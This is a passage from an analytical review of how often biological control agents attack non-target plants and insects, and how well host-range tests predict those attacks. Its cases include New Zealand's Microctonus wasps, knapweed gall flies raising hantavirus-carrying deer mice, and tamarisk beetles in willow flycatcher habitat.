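For the rest of their analysis, Hinz and colleagues counted a release separately for each kind of attack it had caused, which gave 132 cases. They classed 43 as sustained attack, 58 as spillover and 19 as collateral damage, meaning brief feeding on unrelated plants after agent numbers surged. They couldn't confidently classify the other 12.

About 76% of the cases were on plants in the same family as the weed. Of the 32 cases on plants outside that family, 19 were collateral damage. The other 13 came from five insects with broad diets, released against lantana, a tropical American shrub, between 1902 and 1960 with little or no testing. This is good evidence for choosing test plants by how closely they are related to the weed.

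The information available before release gave reason to expect the attack in 70 of the 132 cases (53%). In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the attacked plant. Of those 62 cases, 51 came from releases before 1990.

According to the review, a better choice of test plants could have avoided more than 90% of the unpredicted attacks. This seems optimistic. In most of the 19 cases of collateral damage, the attacked plant had not been tested, and a test list based on relatedness to the weed would leave such plants out. Testing them might not have helped anyway, because the agents can't develop on them and a larval test would probably have cleared the agents. Other plants could not be tested because botanists had not yet noticed them. When New Zealand released a flea beetle against alligator weed in 1981, nobody had recognised that the two related plants it now attacks were present in the country.

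#### A treehopper on garden trees

An incomplete test list can lead to attacks on other plants even in the modern period, as happened with *Aconophora compressa*, a sap-sucking treehopper from Mexico that Australia released against lantana in 1995. It and the gorse pod moth are the only agents from 1991–2008 that caused sustained attack on non-target plants.

The treehopper's main victim was fiddlewood, a popular ornamental tree in the same family as lantana. Nobody had tested the insect on fiddlewood. After the attacks began, researchers surveyed the treehopper's home range more thoroughly and found it on plants from several families, including low numbers on fiddlewood. Hinz and colleagues think that an equally thorough survey earlier would probably have put fiddlewood on the test list, and that tests would then have predicted the attack.

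The treehopper release accounts for three of the 132 cases: the sustained attack, spillover that researchers had predicted, and unforeseen collateral damage. The damage drew public complaints, and the review advises against releasing agents next to residential areas.

#### Predictable, but not to that extent

The "predicted or predictable" category is generous because in 21 of its 70 cases, the evidence suggested some attack but not how much. Nineteen of those 21 involve three weevils on North American thistles: *R. conicus*, *Larinus carlinae* and *Trichosirocalus horridus*.

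The reviewers already knew which plants the agents had attacked when they read the old test reports, so an attack they call predictable may not have looked that way beforehand. They write that limited tests of *L. carlinae* had suggested it was unlikely to attack native thistles. They still count the attack as predictable because surveys in Europe had found the species on several kinds of thistle.

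### Four cases that the tests had cleared

In the remaining four of the 62 unpredicted cases, researchers had tested the plant before release and judged it safe.

The leaf beetle *Zygogramma bicolorata* was introduced to India to control parthenium, an invasive weed. In tests it had not eaten any variety of sunflower, and its larvae can't develop on the plant. In the field, however, it ate sunflower leaves. Researchers found that windblown parthenium pollen was landing on the leaves and prompting the beetles to feed. The feeding decreased as the weed declined, and crop yields did not fall.

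**Tagasaste, in New Zealand.** The broom seed beetle attacked this fodder shrub after small choice tests had suggested it would not.

In New Zealand, the gorse pod moth, *Cydia succedana*, developed on several introduced legumes (Scotch broom, French broom, tree lupin and a trefoil). The release had included untested moths from Portugal.

**Blackwood in South Africa.** In 1982, South Africa released *Trichilogaster acaciaelongifoliae*, a wasp whose larvae form galls in the buds of an invasive Australian acacia. When its numbers were exceptionally high, the wasp also formed galls on blackwood, another introduced acacia, which is grown for timber. In the earlier tests, which were all choice tests, females had tried to lay eggs in blackwood buds but no galls had developed. The galls in the field were stunted, and none have been reported recently.

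The moth's life cycle also matched gorse flowering in New Zealand poorly. Paynter, Fowler and Groenteman (2017), in *Making weed biological control predictable, safer and more effective*, explain that the moth has two generations a year in southern England. The first appears when common gorse flowers in spring, and the second when a smaller gorse species, uncommon in New Zealand, flowers in summer. Researchers had hoped that the second generation in New Zealand would use the autumn flowers of common gorse. Instead, it emerged when few gorse plants were flowering and laid eggs on other legumes that flower in summer.

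None of the four cases involved a native plant, and according to Hinz and colleagues, none caused significant harm to the plant attacked. The other large review, Suckling and Sforza's *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (2014), counts cases differently. It leaves out the sunflower case as negligible and lists the gorse pod moth's attack as predictable. With only four cases, a few such judgments can halve or double the total.

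### What does "under 1%" measure?

Four cases in 1,517 releases is 0.3%, which is where the claim of under 1% comes from. The denominator is a problem because it includes releases from the decades when people ran no host tests or tested only crops. A release without a test can't produce a false negative, so a programme that tested nothing would have a rate of 0%.

Other denominators answer more useful questions.

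| Four cases as a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 1,517 | 0.3% |
| All agents | 457 | 0.9% |
| Attacks that nobody predicted | 62 | 6% |
| Attacks on plants that researchers had tested | about 74 | 5% |

The last row is closest to what people usually mean by a screen's miss rate, which is the share of catchable attacks that testing missed. The 74 is the 70 predicted cases plus the four false negatives. It is approximate, partly because one case can involve many plants. In the native thistle cases, for example, researchers had tested only a few of the species that the weevils later attacked.

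The miss rate depends heavily on which of the attacks that turned out worse than expected count as misses. If all 21 did, the rate would be 25 in 74, or 34%. Counting them all is too harsh, because the researchers who screened *R. conicus* had barely tested native thistles, so they had few results that could have been wrong. But *L. carlinae* should count as a miss, since Louda and colleagues report that it has emerged in Oregon from wavyleaf thistle, which had seemed safe in the tests.

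Adding one agent barely changes the percentages, but it undermines the claim that false negatives have been harmless. Hinz and colleagues themselves identify *L. carlinae* as one of two weed agents that can reduce whole populations of other plants.

A regulator reading a test report wants to know instead how likely an agent is to attack a plant that researchers judged safe from it. Calculating that rate requires the total number of agent-plant pairs cleared in tests, which the review doesn't give. If tests had cleared ten plants for each of the 457 agents, there would be 4,570 pairs. The four known cases involve six or seven plants, so the failure rate would be about 0.15%.

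The overall attack rate would look low largely because test lists include distant relatives and crops that the insect would almost certainly ignore. The rate for close native relatives must be higher, and it matters most.

All these rates also depend on people having noticed the failures. That requires checking plants that had been judged safe after testing, which isn't an obvious use of a small monitoring budget. Where the records didn't show whether researchers had tested a plant, Hinz and colleagues looked at what was usual for agents against the same weed at the time. If that didn't help, they assumed the plant was untested. This rule is reasonable, but it can only lower the number of false negatives.

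### New Zealand, where people went and looked

Most reports of attacks come from chance observations. New Zealand is the main exception, because researchers there have systematically searched for attacks by 33 weed agents. They found eight attacking other plants, which is 24% of the agents surveyed but 16% of the 50 the country had released by 2008.

Paynter and colleagues compare the 24% with a worldwide figure of 8% from Suckling and Sforza. They see no reason why New Zealand's plants should be unusually vulnerable, so they attribute the difference to more searching there. Landcare Research makes the same argument with the newer review's 13% in its summary of a 2020 paper by Paynter and colleagues abroad.

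Attacks probably do go unreported elsewhere, but the rate of eight in 33 comes from a small sample. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 42%, so the true rate could be close to the worldwide one.

Surveyors can also study only agents that have established. About 36% of agents failed to establish in New Zealand, according to Suckling and Sforza. That would be 18 of the 50, almost exactly the number that nobody surveyed, so the rise from 16% to 24% may largely come from excluding insects that died out.

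The worldwide rate needs the same correction. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that 61% of weed agents establish. If that held for the 457 agents, about 279 established, and the 60 that attacked other plants would be 22% of those. This probably overcorrects, because many agents had chances to establish in several countries. They also had more chances to attack other plants, whereas New Zealand's 24% covers attacks in one country. The surveys seem to have found attacks that people would have missed elsewhere, but perhaps not two or three times as many.

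What the surveys found was mild. Five of the eight agents attack native plants, and Paynter and colleagues rate all of that damage as minimal or minor. In several cases nobody should have been surprised:

- The regulator knew that a leaf-mining fly might spill over onto native clematis, and that a thistle beetle might do so onto globe artichoke, and accepted both risks.
- The cinnabar moth, which arrived in 1929 to control ragwort, attacks native groundsels that the original tests had left out.
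- Two beetles released against St John's wort attack its native relatives. Researchers later ran the tests that their predecessors had not, and found the attack predictable.

The two real surprises, the broom seed beetle and the gorse pod moth, are both on the worldwide list of four false negatives. In New Zealand, which has searched hardest for such attacks, tests had wrongly cleared a plant for two of 33 agents (6%), compared with four of 457 (0.9%) worldwide. Two cases can't establish a rate, and both insects feed on seeds and pods, which makes their timing unusually hard to predict. Still, it seems unlikely that half of the world's false negatives happened in New Zealand, so other countries have probably missed some.

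Uneven searching may distort comparisons between other places too. The Pacific islands and Africa outside South Africa have few recorded attacks, and Hinz and colleagues suggest limited monitoring as one reason. Australia also has few attacks for the number of agents released there, despite its long history of research, possibly because its plants are more distantly related to the weeds. Of the releases that led to an attack, 48% in Australia affected native plants, compared with 87% in North America. The reviewers admit that distant relatedness doesn't fully explain the difference, since New Zealand and Hawaii also have distinctive floras but show no similar pattern.

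The Australian surveys by Steel and colleagues don't settle how common false negatives are, because they left out the plants that researchers had cleared.

### How the other counts compare

| Count | Agents covered | Attacked other plants | Harmed or threatened a plant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pemberton, 2000 | 117 in the United States and the Caribbean | 15 (12.8%), native plants only | Not assessed |
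| Suckling and Sforza | 512 worldwide | 43 (8.4%) | 4 (0.8%) |
| Paynter and colleagues | 33 surveyed in New Zealand | 8 (24%) | None |
| Hinz and colleagues | 457 worldwide | 60 (13.1%) | 2 (0.4%), or 3 with the cactus moth |

The entomologist Robert Pemberton's 2000 count covered introductions up to 1994. Hinz and colleagues repeated it for the same regions with releases up to 2008 and found 20 of 211 agents (9.5%) on native plants. They suggest that the drop from Pemberton's 12.8% may be another sign of better testing.

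The two denominators don't seem to match, though. Louda and colleagues describe Pemberton's insects as established, whereas the 211 are all the agents released. It is also hard to see how the number could otherwise have nearly doubled in 14 years. Adding failed introductions would lower the percentage even if nothing else had changed, so this comparison is weak evidence of progress. A firmer result of both counts is that only one agent completed its life cycle on a native plant unrelated to its target.

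Suckling and Sforza covered more agents than the later review by Hinz and colleagues but found fewer attacks. They relied on published reports, while Hinz and colleagues also used theses, unpublished reports and personal contacts. Much of what people know about these attacks seems never to be published in a journal.

#### How bad were the attacks?

Suckling and Sforza focused mainly on severity. They adapted a five-step scale that New Zealand's regulator uses, running from minimal (occasional feeding) through minor, moderate and major to massive (a rapid decline or the loss of a species). They called an attack significant only if it was moderate or worse, meaning it affected a plant population, not just individual plants.

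Of the 43 agents with recorded attacks, 33 had minimal effects and six had minor ones. The other four were the cactus moth and the three thistle weevils. The authors conclude from this that weed biological control has a safety record of over 99%.

That figure treats the 469 agents with no recorded attack as having done no significant harm, but in many cases nobody has checked. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge the lack of follow-up studies, but they think people would probably have noticed a shrinking plant population. Hinz and colleagues believe the same, at least for rare plants in the countries most active in biological control. Yet 53 of the 193 attacks that Suckling and Sforza collected had too little information to score, even though somebody had noticed them. Without earlier counts like those from Nebraska, people could easily miss a common plant becoming somewhat less common over 20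 years.

The evidence that spillover does little lasting damage is better, though it comes from only a few studies. In 1997, Canada released a weevil, *Mogulones crucifer*, against houndstongue, a poisonous rangeland weed. Researchers monitored a native relative of the weed for three years, at sites with and without houndstongue. The weevil attacked the native plant, but the attacks didn't persist where there was no houndstongue. In population models, the weevil made the houndstongue population shrink, while the native plant's population still grew.

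#### Who did the counting?

People who work in biological control produced most of these counts. Hinz works for CABI, an international organisation that develops weed agents, and a CABI fund paid for part of her work on the review. Sforza works at the US government's European laboratory for biological control. Paynter and his colleagues work for Landcare Research, which runs many of New Zealand's biological control programmes. Both global reviews also argue for biological control, and Hinz and colleagues complain that approvals have become harder to get, particularly in the United States.

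These ties don't justify dismissing the numbers. Few other people know where the unpublished reports are, and the review includes doubtful cases and brief outbreaks that a biased reviewer could have justified leaving out. The ties matter more for judgment calls, such as labelling *L. carlinae* predictable or assuming that serious harm would have become known.

Scientists at the Chicago Botanic Garden, a conservation institution, have been more sceptical. The garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a review, led by Kayri Havens, of more than 425 papers. Havens also studied the weevils on Pitcher's thistle. The article claims that insects often fail to damage the target weed and attack beneficial plants instead. "Often" is hard to reconcile with any of the counts above, even New Zealand's. But the papers in the review were about how well insects control weeds,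 and most were not designed to show whether an agent had changed the weed's population growth. If researchers seldom measure this effect on the weed they are trying to control, they probably haven't measured it on many nearby plants.

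## How well are agents that attack insects screened?

The counts in the previous section cover only weed agents, the smaller part of biological control. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, in *Exotic biological control agents*, report 7,094 introductions of invertebrate agents up to 2006, about 80% of them against insect pests and 18% against weeds. For most of that history, nobody had to test whether an agent released against one insect would attack others. Practitioners in Australia began running such tests only in the 1980s. Van Driesche, Murray and Reardon (2004), in *Assessing Host Ranges for Parasitoids and Predators Used for Classical Biological Control*, report that as late as 2004 New Zealand and Australia required a prediction of the agent's host range but most other countries did not. The United States was among the countries without this requirement.

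The few careful comparisons suggest that laboratory tests can distinguish a risky parasitoid from a safer one. But these comparisons cover very few agents, and researchers can test only a small share of the insects at risk.

### Why insects are harder to test than plants

A pest's family may include hundreds, thousands or even tens of thousands of native insect species. For many, museum specimens come with little or no information about where the insect lives or what it eats, and others have not yet been named. Researchers may be unable to find a species they want to test, or may not know how to rear it. They can store plants as seed, but they have to keep insects as breeding colonies, which takes a lot of labour.

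It is also less clear which insects to test. Kinship to the target is a good guide for weed agents, but Van Driesche and colleagues know of no equally simple rule for parasitoids. They suggest that the choice of host may depend on how the parasitoid lives. Koinobionts develop in a living host and must overcome its immune system, often with venoms or viruses. They may more easily follow related hosts onto new plants than attack unrelated insects. Idiobionts, which feed from outside the host, don't need such close adaptation. Their choice of host may depend more on the habitat, the plant, or the leaf mine or gall in which they find it.

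Traits like these have not been good predictors so far. In *Predicting Non-Target Impacts of Parasitoids*, Barratt, Phillips and colleagues list several that biologists associate with a broad or narrow diet. But they also cite an analysis of parasitoids in North America in which such traits explained very little about which ones took up new hosts.

### Choosing and running the tests

Researchers have adapted the centrifugal method from weed control. They still test the pest's relatives first, but they add unrelated insects that live in the same habitat or feed in the same way. They also test species that people value, such as rare insects and agents already used against weeds.

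Ranking tools can make this choice more systematic. A New Zealand tool called PRONTI (Priority Ranking of Non-Target Invertebrates) scores the species in a database by how likely the agent is to meet and harm them, how much they matter, and how easy they would be to test. Researchers can then test the highest-ranked species first, although the ranking leaves out species that nobody has described.

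Experts can also estimate how likely an attack is with a Bayesian network, a diagram of the steps that lead to an attack, with a probability for each step given the earlier ones. In an invented example, experts see a 50% chance that a native moth and a parasitoid will live in the same places at the same time. If they do, there is a 40% chance that the parasitoid searches the moth's food plant, then a 60% chance that it lays eggs in the caterpillars it finds, and a 50% chance that the young survive. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%. If a field trial then shows that the parasitoid hardly ever searches that plant, the experts might cut the 40% to 2%, which lowers the overall chance to 0.3%. They can also use the network to reason backwards from an outcome to the steps that led to it, so finding one parasitised moth in the field would raise the estimates for similar moths. However,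 many of the inputs are usually expert guesses, so the result can look more precise than it is.

#### A wasp that searches for leeks

The searching step made a large difference for *Diadromus pulchellus*, a European wasp that attacks the pupae of leek moth. Jenner and Kuhlmann (2010), in *Refining the implementation of arthropod classical biological control*, describe the tests for its release in Canada, where the moth damages leeks, onions and garlic. They cut their initial list of 24 other insects to 12, partly because they couldn't get enough live specimens of some species.

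The wasp could develop in the three species most closely related to leek moth, including the diamondback moth, a major cabbage pest. In choice tests the wasp clearly preferred leek moth but still attacked some diamondback moths. This was a surprise, because European scientists had studied the diamondback moth intensively and nobody had recorded the wasp on it.

The researchers then planted cabbages infested with diamondback moth between rows of leeks infested with leek moth, and released large numbers of wasps. The wasps parasitised 62% of the leek moth pupae on the leeks and none of the diamondback pupae that the researchers recovered. They also ignored pupae of leek moth, their preferred host, that the researchers had attached to the cabbages. The wasps therefore seem to have searched the leeks and largely ignored the cabbages.

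This is good evidence that the laboratory tests overstated the risk to the diamondback moth. It is weaker evidence about the other two suitable species, which the trial did not include. The leeks were also present throughout, so the trial has the same weakness as a choice test.

#### What the cage does to the result

Test conditions can change the result in either direction. The outcome may depend on the size of the cage, whether it contains plants, and the parasitoid's age, hunger and previous experience. In the leek moth tests, ten-day-old wasps attacked one non-target species more readily than three-day-old wasps did, though both ages could use the same three species as hosts. Another parasitoid attacked more New Zealand weevils in Petri dishes than in larger cages, probably because it ran into them more often.

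Jenner and Kuhlmann are almost certain that parasitism of a non-target insect in 4 of 100 trials doesn't mean 4% parasitism in the field, but nobody has a reliable way to convert a trial result into a field rate. In their experience, laboratory tests typically overestimate an agent's host range, sometimes grossly.

### Two wasps in New Zealand

The best check on such tests comes from two related wasps that New Zealand released against pasture weevils. It introduced *Microctonus aethiopoides* in 1982 to control *Sitona discoideus*, a Mediterranean weevil that damages alfalfa, and *M. hyperodae* in 1991 to control the Argentine stem weevil, which eats ryegrass. In both species, the female lays an egg inside an adult weevil, and the larva feeds there until it emerges and kills its host.

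The two wasps went through very different screens. Scientists ran limited tests on *M. aethiopoides*, found no attacks on other species, and didn't publish their methods. Researchers exposed 23 other weevil species to *M. hyperodae* in quarantine. It parasitised four of them, and its young developed normally in only one, a native weevil called *Irenimus aequalis*. The researchers predicted that the wasp might parasitise one or two native species in the field. They accepted the risk to *I. aequalis* because it had thrived on farmland and become a minor pest.

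After both releases, the entomologist Barbara Barratt and her colleagues tested the wasps again under similar conditions. In the standard no-choice test, they put 20 weevils in a plastic cage with three female wasps for 48 hours, then removed the wasps and waited for their young to emerge. When they had enough weevils, they used five cages with wasps and five without. *Laboratory nontarget host range of the introduced parasitoids Microctonus aethiopoides* (Barratt, Evans and colleagues, 1997) compared the results with weevils collected in three regions.

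| | *M. aethiopoides* | *M. hyperodae* |
|---|---|---|
| Test species in which it laid eggs | 11 of 12 | 5 of 11 |
| Test species in which its young developed | 9 of 12 | 4 of 11 |
| Non-target species attacked in the field | 13, of which 10 native | 2, of which 1 native |
| Highest parasitism of a non-target species in the field | over 70% | under 5% |

The tests ranked the two wasps correctly but understated the difference between them. *M. aethiopoides* developed in about twice the share of test species that *M. hyperodae* did, but in the field it attacked more than six times as many species. The species it attacked included the thistle weevil *R. conicus*, which New Zealand had released to control a weed.

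Both wasps were already in the field when Barratt's team ran these tests, so only the predictions made before release count as forecasts. The 1991 forecast was about right, since by the early 2000s researchers had found *M. hyperodae* in two genera of native weevils, one of them represented by a single insect. The 1982 tests failed to show that the other wasp would attack many native weevil species. Their methods were unpublished, so nobody can tell whether the tests wrongly cleared those weevils or never included them. Two cases are also too few to establish how accurate the method is.

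Parasitism rates in laboratory cages were a poor guide to rates in the field. *M. aethiopoides* parasitised 40–55% of native weevils in the laboratory cages but about 15% in large outdoor cages, close to the rate in a nearby open field.

#### Could anyone have predicted the hosts?

Records from other countries would have given little warning about the wasp *M. aethiopoides*. In its natural range, biologists have recorded it in 12 weevil species in two genera. In New Zealand, Barratt and colleagues count 16 species in eight genera. A survey of alfalfa in southeastern Australia, where the wasp was also introduced as a control agent, found it in only one native species. The difference may be that many native New Zealand weevils have moved into pastures and alfalfa fields, some at high densities, while few native Australian ones seem to have.

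Choosing test species by both habitat and relatedness to the target would have narrowed the search. New Zealand has 178 genera of native weevils, and surveys found 20 of them in alfalfa and grassland. Twelve of the 20 belonged to the same subfamily as the target. *M. aethiopoides* attacked four of these 12 and only one of the other eight, so testing the 12 related genera would have covered four of the five that the wasp attacks. Researchers would still have had to choose which species to test in each genus, and even the later tests covered less than 5% of the species in the subfamily.

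As with the gorse pod moth, host range varies between strains. The *M. aethiopoides* already in New Zealand, which probably came from Morocco, seldom developed successfully in clover root weevil, a newer pest. Wasps from Europe developed in it successfully, and New Zealand has since introduced an Irish strain against that weevil.

#### From attacks to numbers of weevils

A high rate of parasitism may not reduce a weevil population, because the survivors have more food and may produce more young. In *Using Models to Estimate Parasitoid Impacts on Nontarget Host Abundance*, Barlow, Barratt and colleagues (2004) fitted models to counts of native weevils living with the wasp, then removed the wasp from the models to estimate how much the population would grow.

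The logistic model, one of the two kinds they used, shows why the answer depends on how fast the weevil breeds. Suppose a population grows at rate *r* when it is small, levels off at *K* without the wasp, and loses a fraction *m* per unit of time to it:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *mN*

The population settles at *N* = *K*(1 − *m*/*r*), where growth balances the losses, so the wasp reduces it by the fraction *m*/*r*. The same rate of parasitism *m* reduces a slow-breeding weevil's population by a larger fraction because its growth rate *r* is lower.

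In a lowland area where researchers had recorded up to 30% parasitism, the estimated reduction in the weevil population was 8%. At a higher site that the wasp had not yet colonised, the model predicted a 30% reduction if it did. Barlow and colleagues attribute the difference to the weevils breeding more slowly at the higher site. If the wasp killed weevils at the same rate in both places, *r* at the higher site would have to be just over a quarter of its lowland value (0.08 ÷ 0.30). *Progress in risk assessment for classical biological control* (2010) describes a wider move from simply measuring attack rates to using models of this kind, both before and after release.

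The high-altitude prediction matters because the wasps have reached native grassland. Ferguson, Barton and colleagues (2024) surveyed nine tussock grassland sites over two years for *Non-target parasitism of endemic weevils by introduced Microctonus* and found parasitism in several weevils that live only in New Zealand. Some belonged to groups with no earlier records of attack. Parasitism was mostly below 10% and did not occur everywhere.

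They also found that *M. aethiopoides* is established in these grasslands and breeds partly on the native weevils. But three pest weevils can also bring it in from farmland, so the attack seems to be between spillover and sustained attack. These rates are reassuringly low compared with the 70% once recorded in the field, but without counts of the weevils over time, we can't tell whether any species is declining.

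Inwood, Harrop and colleagues (2024) report that *M. hyperodae*, the more carefully screened wasp, now parasitises far fewer Argentine stem weevils than it used to. The leading hypothesis is that the weevil has evolved resistance. If so, the screen's assessment of the risk to native species was correct, but the country has lost part of the benefit for which it accepted that risk.

### Have newer parasitoids become more specific?

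In *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, van Driesche and Hoddle (2016) reviewed published host information for 158 parasitoid species introduced between 1985 and 2015 to see whether practitioners now choose agents with narrower host ranges. They gave each species an index of specificity based on how closely related its hosts are. For example, a parasitoid with genus-level specificity attacks hosts in only one genus.

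| Specificity | 1985–1994 | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| One genus | 21% | 27% | 60% |
| One family or broader | 50% | 40% | 12% |

Parasitoids that attack only a single genus or species rose from 22% of introductions in the first decade to 68% in the last. In each decade, another 11–12% had too little host information to classify.

The trend is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in what people release, but the samples for the later decades are fairly small. If the 1% in the first decade represents at least one species, that decade must include at least 67 of the 158, leaving at most 91 for the other two decades. A little-studied parasitoid will also have few recorded hosts, so it may look more specific than it is.

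The two New Zealand wasps show the value and limits of such an index. Judged by its natural hosts, *M. aethiopoides* would probably have scored at the family level, which would have been a fair warning. *M. hyperodae* would have looked specific to one species, because biologists in Patagonia had found it only on Argentine stem weevil even though related weevils were present. It was the safer wasp, but it could still develop in several other species. The index also doesn't measure how much damage an agent does, which depends partly on which relatives of the pest live in the country of release.

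### How common is harm?

Hajek and colleagues cite two counts of attacks on non-target species by agents released against insects. In North America, 16% of 313 parasitoids had attacked a non-target host. In Hawaii, a 1988 survey of records found reports of non-target attack for 22% of 243 agents. Both figures are higher than the worldwide 13% for weed agents, but the lists and methods differ too much for a close comparison.

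Counts of measured harm are much lower. A 2009 world review of invasive insects found measured effects on native biodiversity for only eight biological control agents (six parasitoids and two predators). The parasitoids included *Compsilura concinnata*, the fly that attacks giant silk moths. More than 2,000 agents have been introduced against insects and other arthropods, so these eight make up under 0.4% of the total.

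As with weed agents, critics say the number is low because researchers haven't searched enough, while some practitioners think the effects are too small to matter. Hajek and colleagues, several of whom work in biological control, defend the method and think critics have exaggerated many of the cases. But they also expect closer study to find more harm, at least locally, and note that researchers have seldom evaluated it properly. The critics therefore have the stronger case about the 0.4%, because it includes only documented cases and can't be used to estimate how often agents do harm.

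Planned surveys would help, but few exist. The people responsible often lack money and agreed methods, and they may not know when to survey, because an agent can stay rare for years before it spreads.

On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, researchers surveyed the parasitoids of native moths and found that introduced agents were the main species attacking them. None of the documented attacks came from an agent released after 1945. This is encouraging, and it is better evidence than a lack of reports because the researchers looked for attacks, but it covers only one group of insects on one island. In New Zealand, Barratt, Ferguson and colleagues tracked *M. aethiopoides* from alfalfa on the valley floor up into native grassland at three locations, which can show how far attack extends beyond farmland.

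Evidence on predators is even scarcer. Hajek and colleagues know of no insect or other arthropod predator released for biological control with a measured effect on its target's close relatives. The two predators in the 2009 review are ladybirds released against aphids. After their arrival, other ladybirds declined because the newcomers ate them, competed with them for food, or both. Tests on the aphids' relatives would not have revealed this harm.

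A narrower diet may not remove the risk of serious harm. Taylor and Snyder argue that when researchers miss part of a fairly specialised agent's diet, the agent may have few non-target effects but unusually strong ones. An agent that does well on an abundant pest can become very numerous, and it then attacks its second host far more heavily than it could if it lived on that host alone.

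## Which harms do host-range tests leave out?

A host-range test shows whether an agent can use a given species. An agent that eats only its target can pass every such test and still do harm, because other animals may eat the agent, compete with it, or live in the plant it destroys. The Nebraska thistles may be an example of this indirect harm. While the weevil *R. conicus* multiplied in the flower heads of Platte thistle, a native fly that feeds in the same heads became scarcer, and Louda and colleagues suspect a major indirect effect. Host-range tests would not have included the fly, because the weevil doesn't eat flies.

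### Gall flies, deer mice and a virus

Spotted knapweed is a Eurasian plant that invades grassland in western North America. In the early 1970s, biologists introduced two gall flies, *Urophora affinis* and *U. quadrifasciata*, whose larvae live in the flower heads and reduce the number of seeds. More than 30 years later, nobody had recorded either fly attacking another plant.

The flies cut seed production substantially but didn't control the weed, because it produces far more seed than it needs. The flies therefore still had plenty of flower heads to breed in and became extremely abundant. Their larvae stay in the seed heads from September to June, where deer mice eat them. In heavily infested areas, larvae make up at least half of the mice's diet in most months and 85% in the winter months when other food is scarce.

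In *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, Pearson and Callaway (2006) studied eight sites in western Montana. Each site had one trapping grid with little knapweed (under 2% cover) and two with a lot (over 20%). They set 100 live traps on each grid for four days every spring from 2001 to 2003, and tested the mice's blood for antibodies to Sin Nombre virus, which causes a lung disease that kills 37% of the people who develop it. The analysis covered 694 mice that had survived the winter.

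In 2002 and 2003, the grids with a lot of knapweed had twice as many mice as the other grids, and more than three times as many mice with antibodies. In spring 2000, a drought had kept many knapweed plants from flowering, and the number of larvae fell by 70%. The following spring, knapweed still covered about as much ground as in later years, but the grids with a lot of it had no more mice than the others. The mice therefore seem to have responded to the larvae and not to the cover from the plants. Another Montana study found the same pattern, but it relied on the same drought.

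*Mitigating Exotic Impacts* (Pearson and Fletcher, 2008) reports stronger evidence from an experiment in which a helicopter sprayed herbicide on a randomly chosen half of each of four plots. By the next year, the sprayed halves had 7% as many fly larvae as the unsprayed halves. After spraying, they also had about half as many mice, and tagged mice there survived about 38% less well. Breeding did not change, and few mice crossed between the halves. Because the herbicide removed the knapweed as well as the flies, the experiment couldn't fully isolate the effect of losing the larvae as food. But the mice's other insect prey did not decline, and earlier studies had found that mice avoid knapweed when it contains no larvae.

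The evidence on the virus is weaker. If the number of mice doubles and the number of infected mice triples, the share infected must rise by half. Pearson and Callaway found only borderline evidence of such a rise (P = 0.065), and even the difference in the number of infected mice was barely significant (P = 0.049). They didn't measure infections in people, but note that Montana ranked second to New Mexico in cases per person. That ranking could have other causes.

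#### From mice back to native plants

Deer mice eat native seeds but seem to avoid knapweed seeds, so extra mice could help the weed. Pearson and Callaway (2008), in *Weed-Biocontrol Insects Reduce Native-Plant Recruitment Through Second-Order Apparent Competition*, tested part of this chain on the plots from the herbicide experiment. They scattered 100 seeds each of bluebunch wheatgrass and the native wildflower arrowleaf balsamroot in cages that either admitted mice or kept them out. Mice reduced the number of established seedlings by 90–97% for balsamroot and 33–53% for wheatgrass.

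Those percentages measure the effect of all the mice, including the ones that would have been there without the flies. To estimate the flies' contribution, the researchers compared sprayed and unsprayed ground. Mice did less damage to balsamroot on the sprayed ground, but the difference was barely significant, and only when the researchers analysed balsamroot separately.

Spraying didn't help balsamroot overall, because the herbicide harmed its seedlings more than having fewer mice helped them. Hinz and colleagues similarly defend biological control by arguing that every method of controlling weeds affects other species. A fair assessment of the gall flies would compare their side effects with those of spraying and of leaving the knapweed alone.

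### Tamarisk beetles and the willow flycatcher

Unlike the gall flies, which did harm because they failed to control their target, tamarisk beetles (*Diorhabda*) did harm because they damaged theirs so heavily. Tamarisks, or saltcedars, are foreign trees that now dominate many riverbanks in the southwestern United States. The southwestern willow flycatcher, which the US government listed as endangered in 1995, nests in them in some areas.

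The beetles strip the trees of leaves. A tamarisk researcher's slides, available from the California Invasive Plant Council (Cal-IPC, 2017), report that beetles cut the trees' seasonal water loss by 65% in the first year and by more than 90% in the second.

For the programme it began in 2005, APHIS chose limited locations in the northern United States, outside flycatcher habitat, according to the Federal Register (2019), the US government's official journal. But the beetles spread further than APHIS had expected, and people deliberately moved them into flycatcher habitat. County agents introduced them at St George, Utah, in 2006, according to the Cal-IPC slides, and tamarisk along the Virgin River lost its leaves in 2008.

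The mistake was in predicting where the beetles would spread, since they ate the trees they were meant to eat. If APHIS had treated a release at one site as a release everywhere the beetles could live, as it later did for the air potato beetle, it could not have relied on distance to protect the flycatcher.

Two conservation groups sued, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Agriculture Department Forced to Re-examine Tamarisk Leaf-eating Beetle Program* (2009) announced that the suit had forced APHIS to re-evaluate the programme. APHIS ended it in June 2010. Dowdy (2010), the agency's director of biological control programmes, told state officials in a memo that work in 13 states had stopped and that APHIS was no longer issuing new permits, though surveys of earlier releases would continue. High Country News reported that the suspension also covered the research permits of Tom Dudley,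 an ecologist who had studied the beetle for more than a decade.

None of this removed the beetles already in the field. By 2013 they were spreading into nesting areas in southern Utah, Nevada and Arizona, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit filed to protect endangered southwestern willow flycatcher*.

It is less clear how much the beetles have harmed the bird. The Federal Register states that defoliation hampered its nesting success, but CBS News reported when the programme ended in 2010 that nobody yet knew the exact effect on the population. *Tamarisk biocontrol using tamarisk beetles* (2010), a literature review, drew on studies of other defoliating insects because the effects on birds of losing so much tamarisk were unknown.

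Practitioners still consider the programme beneficial. The Cal-IPC slides argue that suppressing tamarisk lets native plants return, which could eventually help the flycatcher too. But beetles can strip a stand within a month, while replacement trees take years to grow.

### Apparent competition

Two insect species can reduce each other's numbers without meeting if the same enemies attack both. Ecologists call this apparent competition because the insects seem to be competing. If an agent becomes abundant, its parasitoids and predators may also multiply and attack native insects more heavily.

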